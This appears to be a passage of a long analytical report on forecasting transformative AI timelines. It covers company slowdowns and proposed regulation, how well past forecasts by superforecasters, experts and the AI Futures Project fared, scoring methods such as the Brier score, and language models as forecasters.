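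Gary Marcus's main objection is that language models are unreliable. His best-known forecast, the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong about the pace of progress. In 2025, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized METR's time horizons in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They used everyday examples to argue that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer when there are more of them, and Leonard Cohen spent years on a song while Bob Dylan wrote some in an afternoon. They concluded that nobody could use the graph to make predictions.

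That went too far, because the graph did predict further growth in METR's own measure, and that growth was faster than the long-run trend implied. But Marcus and Davis also ridiculed a claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take people over an hour. Judging by OpenAI's models, they were right about this, since the models still failed at most of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026. Reliability has also improved much more slowly than the ability to do long tasks, if the rough estimate from OpenAI's figures is correct.

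### Learning on the job

Some researchers think the most important missing ability is *continual learning*, which means learning lasting lessons from experience. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so whatever it learns during a job exists only in the text it is working with. It starts the next job without that knowledge unless someone supplies it again.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one. No set of instructions would produce a good player.

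METR's staff were at least five times as fast as outside contractors on code that the staff maintained. A model that starts every task as a newcomer therefore lacks a large advantage that experienced staff have in any job that depends on knowing the organisation.

Developers can't simply keep training a model as it works, because training on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Instead, they let models keep written notes, give them more text to read before they start a task, and release new versions every few months. Nobody has shown whether these measures are enough. If they aren't, models could keep improving at self-contained tasks while companies still need people for most jobs. The problem might delay AI research less than other work, since an AI company can retrain its models on its own code and experiments as often as it likes.

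### Choosing to slow down

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend could break. In 2026, AI companies themselves began to slow some of their work. In mid-August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the leading developers to racing drivers under a yellow flag, although the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work, as EconoTimes reports in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models the same month, and later said it had lost ground to competitors as a result, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

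On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). He said the company wanted better safeguards and wasn't reacting to an incident. According to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and Amodei was prepared to extend the delay.

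A six-week pause is about a third of a doubling at the recent rate, but it could delay a milestone by less than six weeks. If a competitor is three weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't pause, the first company to reach the milestone does so at most three weeks later than if nobody had paused. A pause by one company therefore affects the date much less than a rule that binds every company.

Amodei wants such a rule. The Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes his proposals for a US law. Regulators would set the level of ability above which a company needs particular safeguards, and could block the release of a dangerous model. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Amodei compares his limits on AI's role in research to the control rods of a nuclear reactor.

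A rough calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose a company gets a new model every six months and must wait two and a half months before using it for research. If the new model would raise the speed of research from 1.5 to 1.8 times normal, the wait lowers the average speed over those six months from 1.8 to about 1.7. If the new model would raise it from 2 to 6 times normal, the average falls from 6 to 4.3. The rule would barely matter at today's pace but would slow progress considerably if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

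OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. It suggested tracking this with perplexity, the measure of prediction error that Barnett once extrapolated. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect much of what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

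These were still proposals in early December. The White House had been planning since August to vet the most advanced models before their release, but President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, opposed a slowdown. Competitors that agree to go slower might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, although other good news for the company came out that day.

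### Forecasts that leave out these choices

Most forecasting models have no term for decisions to slow AI development. Forecasters can fit a curve to years of data on compute or task length, but they have only a few months of training pauses to learn from and no precedent for a law that limits the speed of AI research. Many also write their forecasts to help governments decide whether to act, and anyone considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one.

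Forecasts can also influence these decisions. If a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 persuades a government to impose a waiting period, the milestone may arrive later partly because people believed the forecast, even if the forecaster's model of the technology was right.

A date from such a model is therefore a narrower forecast than most readers want. The AI Futures Project's November forecast applies only if there is no "substantial" deliberate slowdown, and the six-week delay shows how hard it can be to tell whether that condition holds. One short delay at one company probably doesn't count as substantial, but repeated delays at several companies might. If a milestone then failed to arrive in 2027, forecasters would disagree about whether the forecast had been wrong.

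Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting how the dates would change under different policies and levels of investment. The difference between the dates with and without a waiting period is more useful to a government than either date alone, because it shows how much time the policy would add.

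## How have past forecasts fared, and can such forecasts be tested?

Nobody can yet grade most forecasts of transformative AI, because their dates haven't arrived. But forecasters have made many short-range predictions about benchmarks, revenue and the uses of AI, and by late 2026 enough of these had resolved to judge their accuracy. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, while some company heads named dates that were too early. This record is weaker evidence about timelines than it looks, because people with very different timelines often make similar short-range predictions.

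### Early predictions

The oldest forecasts did badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

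Researchers did better on narrower questions. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers in 2023 and judged that on the whole they had been "just right". The same group's median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061, but by the end of 2024 researchers' median was 2042. Accurate forecasts of milestones a few years away evidently didn't settle when HLMI would arrive.

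### Forecasts made since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that resolved first. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

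| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to underestimate new technology doesn't explain their errors about AI.

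Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

A group with much shorter timelines did better at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

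| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary computer programs) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
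| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most benchmarks and far off on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from their starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. But many of them also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling even the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

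### The LEAP forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, experts, the public, company heads and himself with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Todd could include his own formal forecasts because he had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. His forecasts on the first two questions below were higher than most other people's.

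| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
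| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks he went wrong mainly because in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. This was a reasonable hedge, but the Epoch AI results show that better forecasts were possible. The median respondent predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd, forecasting months later, expected a lower score even at the end of 2026.

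Todd's comparison covers only a few questions, and they are disproportionately about subjects where AI has done well. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economy-wide output or employment by now.

### An open problem in mathematics

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

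Mathematicians have not formally validated the solution, and Todd thinks that could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, although this claim also rests largely on OpenAI's account. If the main claim fails, someone will have to decide whether any of the other problems is important enough to count.

Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

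### Dates that came too early

Some forecasts were instead too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. A year later Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When that period ended, people were still writing most of the world's software, though Amodei maintained that his forecast had come true inside Anthropic.

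Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. This is useful for judging forecasts about the next product, but it is unclear how to apply it to a milestone several years away. If the delay grows in proportion, an event they expect in three years could take up to nine.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus wrote in March 2026 that he had always thought projections of imminent AGI were widely off the mark. He quotes another writer, Casey Mock, who says the predictions of people worried about AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's main complaint is that these forecasters treated governments as predictable and didn't foresee what officials would do with a technology they had heard was decisive. The benchmark results don't refute this complaint, since someone can be right about the technology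 and still misjudge how people will respond to it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gives numbers month by month. The group compares each number with what happened, estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and adjusts its expectations by the same factor. It first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

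The group's figures imply that the scenario reaches an automated coder about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of that pace it would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028.

The 65% figure combines results that differ widely. A critique on Second Thoughts pointed out that it came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI does in the world. Revenue was then at 80% of the forecast but later exceeded it. According to Todd, the leading company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

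Lifland and colleagues list several misses. Their largest numerical error was about AI's prominence in public opinion, though they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure it. The scenario had China's government merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but they see no sign of that. It also described the leading company as secure enough to stop organised criminals and disgruntled employees, and they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure. The early-2026 chapter, about AI taking over programming, was much more accurate.

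The forecasters are grading their own work, and they have changed the basis for the grade. They removed some outdated predictions and lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the story began. Both changes may be improvements, but an outsider would want to see the grade calculated from a fixed list of predictions.

The group should also have expected progress to be slower than in *AI 2027*, since it meant the scenario to be a fast one. If progress has run at 80% of the scenario's pace, it has probably been faster than most of the team's own medians implied.

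### What one event can show

All these grades concern events on the way to TAI. The arrival of TAI is a single event, so forecasts of it are much harder to test.

Suppose forecaster A gives a 30% chance that TAI arrives by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours B by 1.36 to one, because B gave that outcome 95% and A gave it 70%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then give B a 58% chance of having the better view. If TAI does arrive by then, the evidence favours A by six to one, and the same person should give A an 86% chance.

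Waiting longer adds only modest evidence. If A had also said 60% by the end of 2030 and B 15%, three more years without TAI would raise the likelihood ratio in B's favor to only 0.85 to 0.40, or about two to one. A date passing without TAI would count heavily against A only if A had given a very high probability to TAI arriving by then.

Forecasting tournaments often use the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose forecast A gives transformative AI (TAI) a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecast B gives it 5%. If TAI doesn't arrive by then, A scores 0.09 and B 0.0025. If it does, A scores 0.49 and B 0.90.

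Over many questions, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true chance is always 30%, a forecaster who says 30% averages 0.21 and one who says 5% averages about 0.27. But on any one question, the forecaster who says 5% has a 70% chance of getting the better score, even though the one who says 30% is right about the odds.

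One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, so it would be very weak evidence.

### Why many small questions don't solve the problem

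The outcomes of short-range questions about AI tend to be correlated, so grading many of them provides less evidence than their number suggests. For each of the four AI results in the tournament, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve. If they are treated as a single result, the evidence is closer to three to one.

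The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Readers therefore can't use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The 2025 survey comes closer to testing timelines directly. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with shorter timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

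One reason is that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ mainly in this way. If benchmarks rise over a year as both expected, that does not settle their disagreement. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted that AI would get much better very quickly were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that it has not yet disrupted the economy or daily life.

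Forecasting also becomes harder as the period being forecast gets closer to transformative AI. Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, which many readers later found impressively accurate. He regards the newer scenario as more speculative because, after about two years of fairly ordinary progress, it has to describe AI improving itself, which has no precedent to extrapolate from.

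Deciding what happened can be difficult even for small questions, and whether AI has transformed the economy would be far more open to dispute. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so there was no answer. The RE-Bench result came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

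Readers also hear about some forecasts more than others. If 50 people each make a bold prediction with a one-in-20 chance of coming true, and the predictions are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Anyone whose prediction succeeds will look far-sighted, while critics can write about only the failures. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics may reflect real insight, but one success can't show that without a list of all his predictions, made before anyone knew the results.

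### When the evidence surprises a model

Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of occurring. Filtering out the simulations that didn't match this result corrects the model's inputs but assumes that its structure is sound. A result this unlikely is also evidence against the structure.

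Suppose a reader had been 70% confident in the model, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 30% chance of such an acceleration. Taking METR's estimate at face value, the reader's confidence in the model should fall to

(0.7 × 0.04)/(0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 24%

Now suppose the filtered model gives a 90% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while the reader's other methods give 30%. Weighting these by the reader's new 24% confidence in the model gives 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.76 × 0.3, or 44%. The inputs are invented, and a reader whose other methods pointed to fast progress would get a higher figure. But a reader who used only the filtered model would arrive at 90%, even though the model has just failed an important test.

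The group had already revised the model's early speedup once. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave later dates than the previous version in large part because its early speedup was smaller. Eleven months later, that speedup surprised the group. In November the group considered wrong inputs and missing features of the model as possible explanations, but reached no firm conclusion.

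Lifland had made his forecasts later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August he thought this had helped. In November he had to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier. A model's unknown mistakes can make its dates too late or too early, so allowing for them should widen the forecast in both directions.

Modelling is still useful despite these problems. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the group never asked anyone to trust its model completely, and argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. An explicit model at least let people see that something had gone wrong, whereas someone with only a vague sense that AI was speeding up could have taken METR's report as confirmation.

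### Making forecasts easier to check

A forecast can be graded only if its event and conditions are stated. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues admit that some of them assumed the opposite of what their published explanation implied. Their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a clear improvement, but a long pause would leave the forecasts untested.

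Forecasters can also name intermediate events that would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising at a constant rate, it will reach 50% in about February 2027, so the second event could come soon. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether work that people still supervise counts as automated.

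The most useful indicators are those on which rival forecasters disagree. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will run multi-week projects by a certain date and B thinks there is a 20% chance, either outcome will favour one of them by four to one. That is far more informative than waiting to see whether TAI arrives by the end of 2027. If both said 60%, the outcome would not help show which of them is right.

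Published revisions help too, particularly when forecasters explain what they got wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises its author's estimate of how much longer AI's time horizon is on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer, but now thinks it is about 20 times longer, and he links to the post containing his earlier prediction. Readers can see the size of the error and judge whether his newer forecasts allow for it.

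A series of revisions can also reveal a bias. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict whether their probability for a given date will next go up or down. Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 for years, then moved to 2028 in early 2025 and to about the end of 2029 that August. In 2026 he moved his forecasts for an automated coder earlier again. The researchers AI Impacts surveys have given an earlier median for HLMI in every round since 2016. The samples differ, but a run in one direction suggests that researchers as a group were slow to take in the evidence. Zvi makes this complaint about the large changes after METR's report.

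Ideally, someone other than the forecaster would grade the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential models and compare their predictions with results, as happens with climate and economic models. They say the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check *calibration*, which is whether events a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

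### Language models as forecasters

Language models might eventually make better forecasts than people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives people and models the same questions and scores their forecasts as the answers become known. Some questions concern regularly updated data, such as interest rates and stock prices, and others come from prediction markets. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the questions concern outcomes between a week and ten years ahead.

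The models have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in the year to October 2025, as models overtook them. Superforecasters stayed in first place. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* puts their error score on the market questions at 0.40, against 0.59 for the best AI entrant. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison.

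A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compares a single model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. The tournament results showed how much taking a median improves accuracy, so part of the superforecasters' lead may come from combining forecasts, which developers can also do with models.

In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* assumed that the extra software specialist companies build around a model was worth about nine months of progress. On that assumption, the best systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters, and would catch up in about six months. A few leading human forecasters told Astral Codex Ten that they were no longer sure they could beat AI systems.

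A system that beats every superforecaster on ForecastBench might still be no better at predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range ones with plenty of data. A system can do well on them by knowing, for example, how often an interest rate changes within a month, but there is no such frequency for transformative AI. The long-range questions are still open, so the benchmark can't yet show whether skill at short-range questions carries over to them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy gave little indication of whose long-run views to believe.

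Models are also trained on the same surveys, essays and forecasts that people read. If several models give 2032 as the date for AGI, they may be repeating forecasts from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, and counting their answers as independent evidence would overstate the case for that date. Models are more likely to help forecast indicators that resolve within months, such as next spring's time horizons or the share of research that AI leads, where people can check the answers and learn how far to trust them.
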